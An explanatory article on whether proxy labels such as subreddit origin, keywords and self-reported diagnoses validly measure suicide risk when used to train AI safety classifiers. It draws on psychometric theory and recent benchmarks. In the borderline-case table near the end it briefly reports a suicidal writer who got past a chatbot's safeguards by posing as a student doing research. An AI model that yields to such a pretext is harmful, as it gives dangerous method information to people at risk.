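# Construct Validity of Proxy Labels Used to Train AI Safety Classifiers

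## Proxy labels and the idea of construct validity

A safety classifier is a model that assigns text to a category of risk or harm so that software can block, route or respond to it. A safety classifier around a chatbot is also called a guardrail. Most safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, but expert labels are slow and expensive to produce. Developers therefore often use proxy labels, which record something easier to observe than what they want to detect, such as the forum where a post appeared, a word in it, or a diagnosis its writer mentions.

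A proxy label has construct validity to the degree that evidence and theory support reading it as a measure of the intended attribute, or construct, such as a writer's current suicide risk. The term "construct validity" comes from psychology, where researchers in the 1950s faced the same problem with scores on mental tests.

### From a forum post to an action

Suppose a developer collects posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts, and labels them all "suicidal". The developer labels posts from other Reddit forums "not suicidal", trains a classifier on both sets, and uses it to screen messages people send to a chatbot. If a message scores high, the chatbot displays a crisis line number.

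The forum name is an origin label here, a proxy that depends only on where a text came from. In *Text Psychometrics*, for example, Low, Mair and colleagues downloaded posts from eleven subreddits (sections of Reddit), including SuicideWatch, and tested how well language models could identify each post's subreddit.

Four steps connect the writer's state of mind to the crisis line number. A written definition describes the construct, labels apply that definition to examples, a classifier trained on the labels produces a score, and the score determines the action. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other three work.

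"Suicidal" can mean a passing wish to be dead, an intention with a plan, or an attempt ten years ago, and a written definition has to specify which. The developer in the example has only the name of a forum, with no written definition. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrate the problem with the term "aggressiveness". If one investigator uses it for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it does not.

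Even a good definition does not help if the labels are not based on it. When the label depends only on the forum, a woman who writes in r/SuicideWatch about her brother's death is labeled "suicidal", while a man who describes a plan to kill himself in a forum about student debt is labeled "not suicidal".

The classifier then learns whatever features of the text predict the label. Some of these will concern suicidal thoughts, and others may concern the forum's habits, such as its stock phrases or typical post length. Low and colleagues consider it more reasonable for a model to mistake a text about someone else's suicide, or about thoughts long past, for a high-risk case than to flag text that has nothing to do with mental health. With an origin label, however, the classifier is trained to make the first error, because such posts get the same label as every other post from the forum.

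The last link fails when the setting changes or when the score isn't good enough to justify the action. Messages to a chatbot differ from Reddit posts, and the people who write them may differ too. Low and colleagues also studied conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service, and their two datasets illustrate how large such differences can be. Crisis Text Line conversations are dialogues with users who are 79% female and 76% under 25, while Reddit posts are monologues from a population that is mostly male and older. A score good enough to justify showing a phone number may also be far from good enough to justify calling the police.

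### Kinds of proxy label

Besides origin, developers commonly use four proxies. A keyword label depends on whether a text contains, or lacks, certain words or phrases. Low and colleagues point out that a list containing "suicide attempt" will miss "attempted suicide", and that word counts generally ignore context such as negation. But keyword lists reliably catch obvious terms, whereas a high-performing neural network looking for eating disorders can miss the word "anorexia".

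Mental health researchers also often use self-reported diagnosis as a proxy. They search social media for statements such as "I have depression" and treat the writers as patients. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, describe both this practice and forum membership as proxies with poor validity. They note that self-reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with structured diagnostic interviews.

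Flags from users or moderators record a reaction to a text, so a threat that nobody reads is never flagged. If a reader reports a message as threatening, the label shows that one person objected to it. If a moderator removes the message, the label shows that the moderator thought it broke a site rule.

Finally, a developer can use a large language model, known as an LLM judge, to label the texts. The prompt might define loneliness, give some examples, and request a score from 0 to 1 for each text. Each label reflects one model's reading of the text under one set of instructions, and small changes in a prompt's wording can considerably alter a model's performance.

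### Construct validity in psychological testing

Cronbach and Meehl's article grew out of a committee of the American Psychological Association, which met in the early 1950s to specify what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. Predictive validity concerns a test's agreement with an independent criterion measured later, and concurrent validity concerns its agreement with one measured at about the same time. Content validity concerns whether the test items sample the full range of behaviour that interests the tester. Construct validity applies when no criterion or range of content is entirely adequate to define the attribute. Suicidal intent seems to be such an attribute, because a clinician's rating, a questionnaire and a later attempt are all evidence of it, but none of them is the intent itself.

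To show how construct validation works, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, this correlation is enough to justify it. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further results help to decide between them. Test X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A theory of anxiety can explain this whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, while a theory of ambition cannot. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of expected relations among constructs and observations a nomological network.

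They wanted to estimate how valid a test is, not just whether it is valid. Suppose that creativity, by definition, excludes knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that demands creative solutions, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share is therefore between 36% and 84%, and further studies can narrow the range.

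One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples applies almost directly to origin labels. Thurstone and Chave had tested a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who did not attend. If the two groups had scored alike, that would have been evidence against the scale. But Cronbach and Meehl expected only a coarse match between scores and attendance, because attendance is an imperfect indicator of attitude. Too close a match would also be a sign of invalidity, since the attitudes of the two groups should overlap. By the same reasoning, a classifier that separates r/SuicideWatch from the rest of Reddit almost perfectly should worry its developer. Some people who post there are not suicidal and some suicidal people post elsewhere, so if the classifier measured the writer's state of mind, scores from the two sources would overlap somewhat.

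Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a measure can become more accurate than the crude criterion it was based on. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what felt hot, and it later proved far more consistent than the sense of touch. A classifier might improve on its forum labels in the same way. Showing this would require evidence from another source, because agreement with the labels cannot show that the classifier is more accurate than they are.

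Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turn part of the reasoning behind construct validity into a procedure. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and warn that a shared method can make scores agree even when the traits differ. They therefore propose measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Convergent validity requires that measures of the same trait by different methods agree. Discriminant validity requires that they agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

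Many published tests did badly on this comparison. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended much more on the peer-rating method than on courtesy. Labeling posts by subreddit name is also a method in this sense, so a depression classifier and a suicide classifier trained on such labels may agree largely because both respond to the style of a support forum.

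In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on 56 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, using results from 53 models. Model rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. When scored for accuracy, results on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The weak correlations show that a shared name is poor evidence that two benchmarks measure the same construct. They do not show which benchmark is flawed, since two benchmarks may define a concept in different but defensible ways.

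The table below gives the main kinds of evidence as they apply to a suicide-risk classifier.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The labelled examples cover the range of ways in which the construct appears | The data include indirect statements as well as the word "suicide" |
| Convergent validity | The measure agrees with other measures of the same construct | Scores rise with the same writers' answers on a validated suicide-risk questionnaire |
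| Discriminant validity | The measure separates the construct from different ones | Scores do not simply follow grief or general sadness |
| Criterion validity | The measure agrees with an independent standard | High scores precede more suicide attempts |
| External validity | A result holds for people, platforms and text outside the original data | A classifier that learned from Reddit also works on chatbot messages |
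| Reliability | Raters or repeated measurements give the same answer | Two raters assign the same label to a post |

### Messick and Borsboom on what validity is

The psychologist Samuel Messick objected to treating these as separate validities from which a test maker could pick. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that they all contribute to a single judgement of how far evidence and theory justify a particular interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation, not the test. Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out important parts of the construct, as the r/SuicideWatch label leaves out suicidal people who post elsewhere. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct consistently affects the scores, as the forum's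 style does.

Messick also divides the evidence into six aspects: content, substantive theory, the structure of the scoring, generalizability, relations with external measures, and consequences. Under consequences, harm to a group does not by itself make a use of the test invalid, but harm caused by construct underrepresentation or irrelevant variance does count against it. If a crisis tool overlooks older men because few of them post in the forum that supplied its labels, that is a measurement failure as well as a social harm.

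This framework reached machine learning largely through research on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied measurement theory to computational systems. According to the summary in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), they treat construct validity as a matter of degree that depends on context and has seven dimensions, including content, convergent and predictive validity. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) restates Messick's six aspects of construct validity and notes that machine learning practitioners mostly know only one, the prediction of external criteria.

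Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Correlations with other measures may help an investigator check this, but they don't make a test valid. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, attributes the disagreement to Borsboom treating validity as a property of measuring instruments and Messick treating it as a property of inferences. So for Borsboom, "this label measures suicidal intent" is a factual claim whose truth doesn't depend on how anyone uses the label, while for Messick the question is how well a developer can justify a given interpretation and use.

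The difference matters for the r/SuicideWatch label because a developer who follows Messick can defend the label by claiming less for it. The label strongly supports the interpretation "this person wrote in a forum about suicide", which may be enough for a study of online support. It gives much weaker support to "this person is at risk now", and even weaker support to any drastic action on that basis.

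Borsboom's condition leaves less room for adjustment. Suicidal intent leads some people to post in the forum, so there is a causal path from the attribute to the label. But grief and worry about a friend lead to the same label, and every post in the forum receives the same value, whether it expresses a fleeting thought or a detailed plan. The label might also correlate with suicide risk only because loneliness contributes to both, in which case it would be a useful predictor of that risk but not a measure of it.

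Low and colleagues suggest testing the causal condition for anxiety by randomly assigning people to a relaxing or a stressful task, asking them to write about how they feel, and checking whether the classifier's scores differ. Nobody could ethically do the same with suicidal intent, so an auditor has to reconstruct how the labels came about. That is probably the best place to begin with any proxy label, because a label's history often reveals causes unrelated to the construct. Borsboom's condition is harder to apply to a category such as "harmful request", because a company's policy may partly define the category and it is not obvious what attribute exists apart from that policy. Messick's question about justified interpretation and use seems more workable there.

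### Random noise and construct error

Label errors can be random or systematic, and the share of wrong labels does not distinguish the two. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 posts express current suicidal thoughts. If a careless process flips each label independently with a probability of 20%, about 2,000 labels will be wrong. Suppose instead that the label records whether a post came from a support forum, which supplied 5,000 of the posts, 4,000 of them suicidal. Then 2,000 labels are also wrong, because 1,000 forum posts are not suicidal and 1,000 posts from elsewhere are.

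Now consider 500 posts in the forum by bereaved relatives who are not suicidal themselves. With random flips, about 100 of them carry the label "suicidal" and 400 do not, so a classifier can still learn that such posts are usually not suicidal. With the forum label all 500 count as suicidal, and the classifier learns precisely that. For the random flips the general relation is

P(label "suicidal" | text) = 0.2 + 0.6 × P(truly suicidal | text).

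The right-hand side rises whenever the true probability rises, and both pass one half at the same point. Given enough examples, a classifier can therefore learn to rank posts correctly and divide them at the right point. More data reduces the effect of random errors, but adding data from the same forum only helps the classifier learn the forum label more precisely.

Test set scores can also be misleading. If the correct label can be determined from the text, a perfect classifier will score only about 80% on the dataset with randomly flipped labels. A classifier that perfectly reproduces the forum label will score 100% on the other dataset, even though it is wrong about 2,000 posts.

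Real labelling errors are rarely purely random. Low and colleagues report one case that comes close: their software could not read about 3% of a language model's answers, and they replaced each of these with a random score. Human raters tend to err on ambiguous or ironic posts, and errors that depend on the text in this way can also teach a classifier something false. Labels can be consistent and still be wrong. Two people who look up a post's subreddit will agree every time, so the forum label would get a perfect score for agreement between raters.

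### Precision, recall and the base rate

Developers usually report a few standard figures for a classifier's performance, all based on comparing its output with a reference standard, meaning the judgement, record or outcome they treat as correct. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 chatbot messages, 100 of which come from people at risk.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
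| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.24. The base rate is the share of true cases among all messages, here 1%.

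AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the threshold chosen for flagging. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every true case scores higher than every non-case.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Low and colleagues used balanced test sets of 600 conversations, half of them true cases. On such a set, the classifier in the table would correctly flag 240 cases and wrongly flag 15 non-cases, for a precision of 94%, although its recall and false positive rate would be the same as before.

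The column headings matter just as much. If the developer sorts Reddit posts into the two columns by subreddit, a recall of 80% means that the classifier flagged 80% of the posts from r/SuicideWatch, whatever their writers' state of mind. Chatbot messages do not come from a subreddit, so the developer needs another reference standard before computing any of these figures for them.

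## Defining what the classifier should detect

Before anyone can label messages "at risk" or "not at risk", they have to define both labels. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My roommate took all her pills because she wants to die, and now I can't wake her. What do I do?" A classifier for suicide content could be measuring at least four things about this message.

| Construct | Question | Answer for this message |
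|---|---|---|
| Topic | Is the text about suicide? | Yes |
| Content harm | Could the text lead its readers to harm themselves? | Probably not, since it neither encourages suicide nor gives instructions |
| Author risk | Is the writer at risk of suicide? | Nothing suggests it |
| Response | What should the recipient do? | Tell the user to call an ambulance immediately |

Someone may be dying, but the chatbot would treat this message as one of its least urgent if it chose its response by author risk alone.

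Researchers often use one name for different constructs. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond the Flag* that "suicide content detection" can refer to content harm or author risk, and that the two are not interchangeable.

Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, chose content harm as the target for detection. They collected 43,244 items from Korean social media, question-and-answer sites and forums, and medical experts sorted 452 of them into five categories. Illegal content encourages or assists suicide, and a moderator reports it to the police and to the site. Harmful content is legal but clearly tends to cause suicide or self-harm, so the moderator asks the site to remove it. Potentially harmful content may trigger some readers and leave others unaffected or even help them, so the moderator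 decides case by case. Harmless content, such as prevention advice, and content unrelated to suicide both stay online.

The harm a post does can easily differ from the risk to its author. Someone who advertises illegal drugs for use in suicide may be in no danger, but the advertisement still belongs in the worst category. A post by someone who wants to die may do little harm to readers. The illegal category also depends partly on Korean law, so the same post might get a different label in another country.

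Some datasets nevertheless put both constructs on one scale. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a dataset of Chinese group chats on Telegram, has six classes that run from irrelevant content to inducing suicide or verbal aggression. A classifier trained on this scale will give high "suicide risk" scores both to people in danger and to people who urge others to die.

Response is a separate construct because it depends on what the recipient can do. A helpline may be able to send an ambulance, while a chatbot usually can't. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared AI companies' public policies as of February 2026. Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI combined hotline details with grounding exercises. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

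Researchers can also measure the chatbot's response directly. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote ten profiles of artificial users, each with a risk level (none, low, high or immediate) and a tendency to disclose more or less of that risk. The researchers simulated 90 conversations between these users and general-purpose chatbots, and three clinicians independently rated each conversation. The profiles set each user's risk level in advance, so the ratings could focus on how the chatbot handled it.

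### Topic and harm in therapy transcripts

Therapy sessions are a good test of whether a classifier detects harm or only topic, because a competent therapist discusses painful subjects without doing damage. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation systems on 258 counselling transcripts. Earlier researchers had rated 154 of the sessions high quality, because the counsellor showed empathy and focused on the client's perspective, and 104 low quality, because the counsellor mostly gave orders or potentially harmful advice. If both groups cover similar subjects, a system that reacts to topic should flag them about equally often, while one that reacts to harm should mostly flag the low-quality sessions.

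Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the annotated material, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category for financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors give advice routinely, so most of these flags are probably weak evidence of harm.

Kim and colleagues also compared the flags with labels that two of them had assigned by hand. They report recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of non-cases that a system correctly does not flag. Readers can calculate the false alarm rates from these two figures.

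| System | Recall | Balanced accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 9% | 0.53 | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 3% | 0.51 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 0.51 | 33% |

Llama Guard flagged almost the same share of cases and non-cases, so its flags had practically nothing to do with the labels.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the systems miss much of the harm in these conversations, but it is unclear which kind of harm the labels measure. The two annotators applied OpenAI's content categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, yet in their results Kim and colleagues describe the same kind of labels as marking "toxic therapist responses". A counsellor who dismisses a client's grief may be a harmful therapist without violating any of OpenAI's categories. The low recall could therefore come from poor classifiers, a mismatch between constructs, or both.

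Kim and colleagues expected low-quality sessions to score higher for harm, but they don't report results separately for low- and high-quality sessions, so we can't tell whether this happened. Their flag rates do suggest that OpenAI's endpoint and ShieldGemma don't flag counselling just because it deals with sensitive subjects.

### Message, conversation or person

A definition also has to specify whether the label applies to a single message, a conversation, a series of conversations or a whole account.

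The base rate can change depending on whether the classifier's unit is a message or a conversation. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) built guardrails for mental health chatbots and tested them on conversations in which psychologists played patients. Other psychologists labelled 1,134 user messages from 67 conversations. They marked 3.7% of the messages as unsafe, but 25.4% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe message. A precision figure for messages therefore doesn't apply to conversations.

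False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe messages, and a safe conversation contains 17 messages, about the average in MindGuard. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^17, or about 16%. A developer who interrupts conversations at the first flag would therefore interrupt roughly one in six safe conversations.

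Krishnan and colleagues note that two well-known Reddit datasets label users based on their posting history, whereas a moderation endpoint scores one message at a time. If a developer copies a user's label to each of their posts, a high-risk user's question about a broken laptop is labeled high-risk too.

The label for a single message can depend on the messages before it. For example, "Yes, most nights" is alarming if the chatbot has just asked about suicidal thoughts, but not if it has asked about television. When the MindGuard psychologists labelled a message, they saw all the earlier messages but not the chatbot's reply, which matches the information available to a classifier when it has to act.

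### Past, current or imminent

The definition also needs a time frame. Saltz and Leibowicz describe past attempts and self-injury as the strongest predictors of suicide, but note that a person can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. An attempt ten years ago therefore helps forecast suicide risk but is weak evidence of what the writer intends now. A classifier used to decide who gets long-term follow-up should probably count it, while one used to decide whether to interrupt a conversation should count it only alongside other signs.

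Clinicians handle this by recording different periods separately. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (Columbia scale) is a structured interview that many datasets cite as the basis for their labels. Its full form, in County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, has one column for the person's lifetime and another for the recent past. The recent column covers the past month for suicidal thoughts and the past three months for suicidal behaviour.

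### What the Columbia scale distinguishes

The scale has five levels of suicidal thoughts:

1. a wish to be dead or not to wake up
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, intention or plan
3. thoughts that include a method, without intention to act
4. thoughts with some intention to act, without a specific plan
5. thoughts with a specific plan and some intention to carry it out

The interviewer then rates the most severe thoughts for frequency, duration, controllability, deterrents and reasons. One person at level 2 may have a fleeting thought of suicide once a month, while another may be unable to stop thinking about it for hours.

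The form covers behaviour in its own section. An actual attempt is a potentially self-injurious act with at least some wish to die, whether or not it causes injury. In an interrupted attempt, someone or something stops the person before the act, and in an aborted attempt the person stops themselves. Preparatory acts include buying pills for an attempt or writing a suicide note. The form also records self-injury without any wish to die as a separate item and grades the medical damage from actual attempts.

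Unlike an interviewer, an annotator who reads a post can't ask about each of these. If the writer doesn't mention a plan, they may not have one or may have left it out. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) shows how a dataset can separate what is absent from what is unknown. Helpline operators marked each of the five levels as present or absent, and used other codes for questions they had not asked or the caller had not answered. The researchers then defined "at risk" as level 1 or 2 and "high risk" as level 3, 4 or 5. Because one call can contain thoughts from both groups, they treated the two categories as separate yes-or-no questions.

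Datasets that cite the Columbia scale may differ from it considerably. Krishnan and colleagues use four levels. "Indicator" means suicide is mentioned with no sign of personal risk, and "Ideation" means hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without concrete planning. "Behavior" includes considering a method, having access to means and expressing urgency. "Attempt" covers past and imminent attempts, goodbyes and suicide notes. The prompt in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) for a different Reddit dataset with similar level names counts preoccupation with a lost job or a chronic disease as "Ideation" and defines "Behavior" only as "actions with higher risk".

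MindGuard has just three categories: safe, self-harm and harm to others. Farinhas and colleagues chose them because clinicians have different obligations in each case. Risk of suicide calls for assessment and safety planning with the patient, while a credible threat against someone else, or the abuse of a child, can create a legal duty to protect or report. The safe category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work", because needless escalation can discourage people from confiding in the chatbot.

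The next table applies the written definitions to six cases.

| The writer... | Columbia scale | Krishnan and colleagues | MindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| wishes not to wake up | Thoughts, level 1 | Ideation | Self-harm |
| has thought of a method but would never use it | Thoughts, level 3 | Behavior | Self-harm |
| wrote a suicide note yesterday | Preparatory act | Attempt | Self-harm |
| attempted suicide ten years ago and has had no such thoughts since | Actual attempt, lifetime only | Attempt | Safe |
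| cuts to relieve stress, with no wish to die | Non-suicidal self-injury | No clear level | Self-harm |
| asks how to help a suicidal friend | Not applicable | Indicator | Probably safe |

The ten-year-old attempt gets the highest level in one scheme and the lowest in another. Each label is correct under its own scheme, but a developer who merged the two datasets would train a classifier on contradictory examples.

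In MindGuard, Farinhas and colleagues define self-harm messages as those that indicate "imminent risk", but their examples include any direct or indirect suicidal thoughts. Someone who wishes not to wake up may have felt that way for years without being in imminent danger. The label seems closer to "a clinician would want to follow this up", which is a judgement about how to respond to the message.

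### The "Beyond the Flag" benchmark

To respond differently to a passing thought of suicide and a concrete plan, a chatbot needs a classifier that can tell them apart. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether existing moderation systems can do this. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch during one week in May 2026, and a psychiatrist on the team labelled 127 of them Indicator, 54 Ideation, 123 Behavior and 212 Attempt.

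OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores for self-harm, intent and instructions, which the researchers converted into these levels using cut-off points they set by hand. They compared the result with language models given a prompt in which the psychiatrist defined each level and gave some examples. They also trained simpler classifiers on the posts.

Two of their performance measures are central to the argument. High-risk F1 measures how well a system identifies posts labeled Behavior or Attempt, treated as one category. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all four levels, so the 54 Ideation posts count as much as the 212 Attempt posts. The first row below, added for comparison, shows the scores of a rule that labels every post "Attempt".

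| Method | High-risk F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label every post "Attempt" | 0.787 | 0.146 |
| OpenAI moderation, weighted scores | 0.860 | 0.395 |
| Word-frequency classifier trained on the posts | 0.858 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o with the clinical prompt | 0.724 | 0.509 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the clinical prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning step by step | 0.710 | 0.435 |

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the moderation endpoint separates high from low severity well but measures severity poorly. The first half of this conclusion is weaker than the endpoint's high-risk F1 of 0.860 suggests, because this metric is not very informative when two thirds of the posts are high risk. Of the 516 posts, 335 are high risk, so a rule that flags every post has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.65 and an F1 of about 0.79. The paper instead compares the endpoint with random guessing,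 which scores only 0.565 and makes the endpoint look much better. GPT-4o scores below the rule that flags every post, although it extracts more information from the posts.

The second half is better supported. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Haiku's macro F1 is 0.519 to 0.599, well above the endpoint's 0.354 to 0.439. The endpoint also often rated posts as too severe, placing 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in Attempt. A service that relied on these levels would treat many people as emergencies when they are not. However, no method did well on Ideation, where the best F1 was 0.324.

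It is harder to say why the prompted models did better. The psychiatrist who labelled all 516 posts also wrote the definitions and the prompt, and two colleagues checked only 20 of the labels. The psychiatrist wrote the prompt before labelling any posts, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the labels. But the prompt still gave the language models this psychiatrist's criteria, which the endpoint did not have. As Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge, a higher score means closer agreement with one clinician, not necessarily a more accurate assessment of risk. The hand-set cut-offs may also have disadvantaged the endpoint.

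A cleaner test would give the same model the level names with and without their definitions. Krishnan and colleagues did not run this test. They tried three versions of the prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with macro F1 between 0.508 and 0.526, but all three included the definitions.

Park and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for content harm. With only the names of the five categories, GPT-3.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.19. Category descriptions raised it to 0.25, the names of 25 subcategories to 0.32, and descriptions of those subcategories to 0.36. So definitions can improve a model's labels considerably, although GPT-3.5 is old and newer models may need less help. But category descriptions alone reduced the share of illegal or harmful items that the model caught from 66% to 58%.

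The benchmark also takes every post from r/SuicideWatch, so it lacks the wider range of writing from which moderation systems are supposed to pick out self-harm content. The researchers favoured posts that seemed to belong to rarer levels, so the proportions don't show how common each level is in the forum.

Krishnan and colleagues tested the systems on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which were unrelated to suicide. The prompted models reached a high-risk F1 between 0.84 and 0.93, while the endpoint fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. The researchers attribute the drop to the endpoint rating low-risk sentences too high, but it must also have missed high-risk ones. Flagging all 405 sentences, 135 of which were high-risk, would give an F1 of 0.50, and no system that catches every high-risk sentence can score lower. Even if the endpoint had flagged every low-risk sentence, it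 must have missed at least 24 high-risk ones to score 0.43 or less. For a crisis classifier, missing high-risk messages is a more serious failure than over-escalation. It is uncertain whether the endpoint would also miss high-risk messages from real people, because people in distress rarely write in single tidy sentences.

### A written definition for a chatbot crisis classifier

A developer could start by defining the label as a description of what the user has disclosed about their own suicidal thoughts and actions, with "current" meaning within the past month. The label applies to the user's latest message, read together with the earlier messages in the conversation.

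| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0. No disclosed risk | The user has expressed no current suicidal thoughts |
| 1. Thoughts | The user currently wishes to be dead or thinks about suicide, but mentions no method, intention or plan |
| 2. Method, intention or plan | The user is currently considering a method, intends to act or has a plan, or has prepared for or attempted suicide in the past three months |
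| 3. Immediate danger | The user is attempting suicide, has just done so, or intends to within a day |
| Unclear | The messages fit more than one level, and the chatbot should ask |

The line between levels 1 and 2 comes from the Arabic helpline study, and the time limits for thoughts and behaviour come from the Columbia scale. The one-day limit for level 3 is a judgement call that clinicians should review.

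Annotators also answer two yes-or-no questions: whether someone other than the user is in immediate danger from suicide, and whether the user injures themselves without wishing to die. The message about the roommate gets level 0 and a "yes" to the first question, and that "yes" is enough to trigger an emergency response.

The definition excludes grief, prevention advice, research and news about suicide unless the user also discloses personal risk. It also excludes threats of violence, which need their own classifier and procedures. It does not cover whether an answer would contain dangerous information, because that belongs in a content policy. The levels are not forecasts, and level 0 does not mean the user is safe.

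| Borderline case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This job is killing me" | 0 | The phrase is a metaphor, and nothing else points to suicide |
| "I don't see the point of anything any more" | Unclear | Hopelessness may or may not involve thoughts of death |
| "Yes", after the chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts | 1 | The question supplies the meaning |
| An attempt ten years ago, with no thoughts since | 0 | The attempt is outside the time limit |
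| An attempt last month, with no thoughts now | 2 | The attempt is recent, even though the user denies current thoughts |
| A question about methods "for a novel", with no other signs | 0 | The content policy decides whether the chatbot answers |
| The same question after the user has said they want to die | 2 | The earlier message makes the stated purpose doubtful |

As a real example of the last case, Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by a writer who, while actively suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be a student doing research.

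## Tracing where the labels came from

A developer who wants to use an existing dataset has to check whether its labels fit the written definition. The dataset's name is little help, since a "suicide risk" label can come from a psychiatrist or from the name of a forum. An auditor can find out by writing a label history, which answers six questions:

1. Who or what assigned the label?
2. What evidence did they use?
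3. Does the label apply to a message, a conversation or a person?
4. How did the developers choose the examples, especially the negative ones?
5. What did they filter out?
6. Which later datasets and models reuse the texts or the labels?

The questions need separate answers for each class, because developers often produce positive and negative labels in completely different ways. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017) describes one example, the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD). The next table gives the answers to the first five questions for RSDD.

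| | Diagnosed users | Control users |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what assigned the label | A search pattern, then three laypeople, at least two of whom had to agree | A rule |
| Evidence | A post such as "I was just diagnosed with depression" | No posts in mental health subreddits and no mental health terms anywhere |
| Unit | Person | Person |
| Choice of examples | Everyone with a matching post between 2006 and 2016 | The 12 most similar users for each diagnosed user, judged by the subreddits they post in |
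| Filters | Users with fewer than 100 earlier posts, and all posts about mental health | Users much more or less active than the diagnosed user |
| Number | 9,210 | 107,274 |

The two labels use different criteria. "Diagnosed" means that someone once claimed to have a diagnosis, which doesn't show that they were depressed when they wrote any particular post. "Control" means that someone never wrote about mental health, so it includes some depressed people and excludes many healthy people who do write about it, such as a nurse or a woman with a depressed brother. Yates and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the claimed diagnoses and that they miss depressed people who never mention one.

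The answers are often scattered across several documents. In *Disordering Datasets* (Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas, 2022), three researchers independently read the files of three mental health datasets. They also read the README files, websites, ethics applications and later papers that used the data, then compared notes. An auditor can do the same, and should write "unknown" where the documents don't contain an answer.

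One of their three datasets shows why the second question matters. In the 1960s, British schoolchildren wrote essays about the life they imagined having at 25, and the dataset pairs each essay with a score for problem behaviour. A child who wanted to join the navy scored 4, and a child who wanted to be a hospital matron scored 57. Nothing in the two essays explains the difference, because the scores came from teachers' assessments of the children at school. Mathur and colleagues worry that a model trained on such data could treat poverty as a sign of a troubled child.

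### The main mental health datasets

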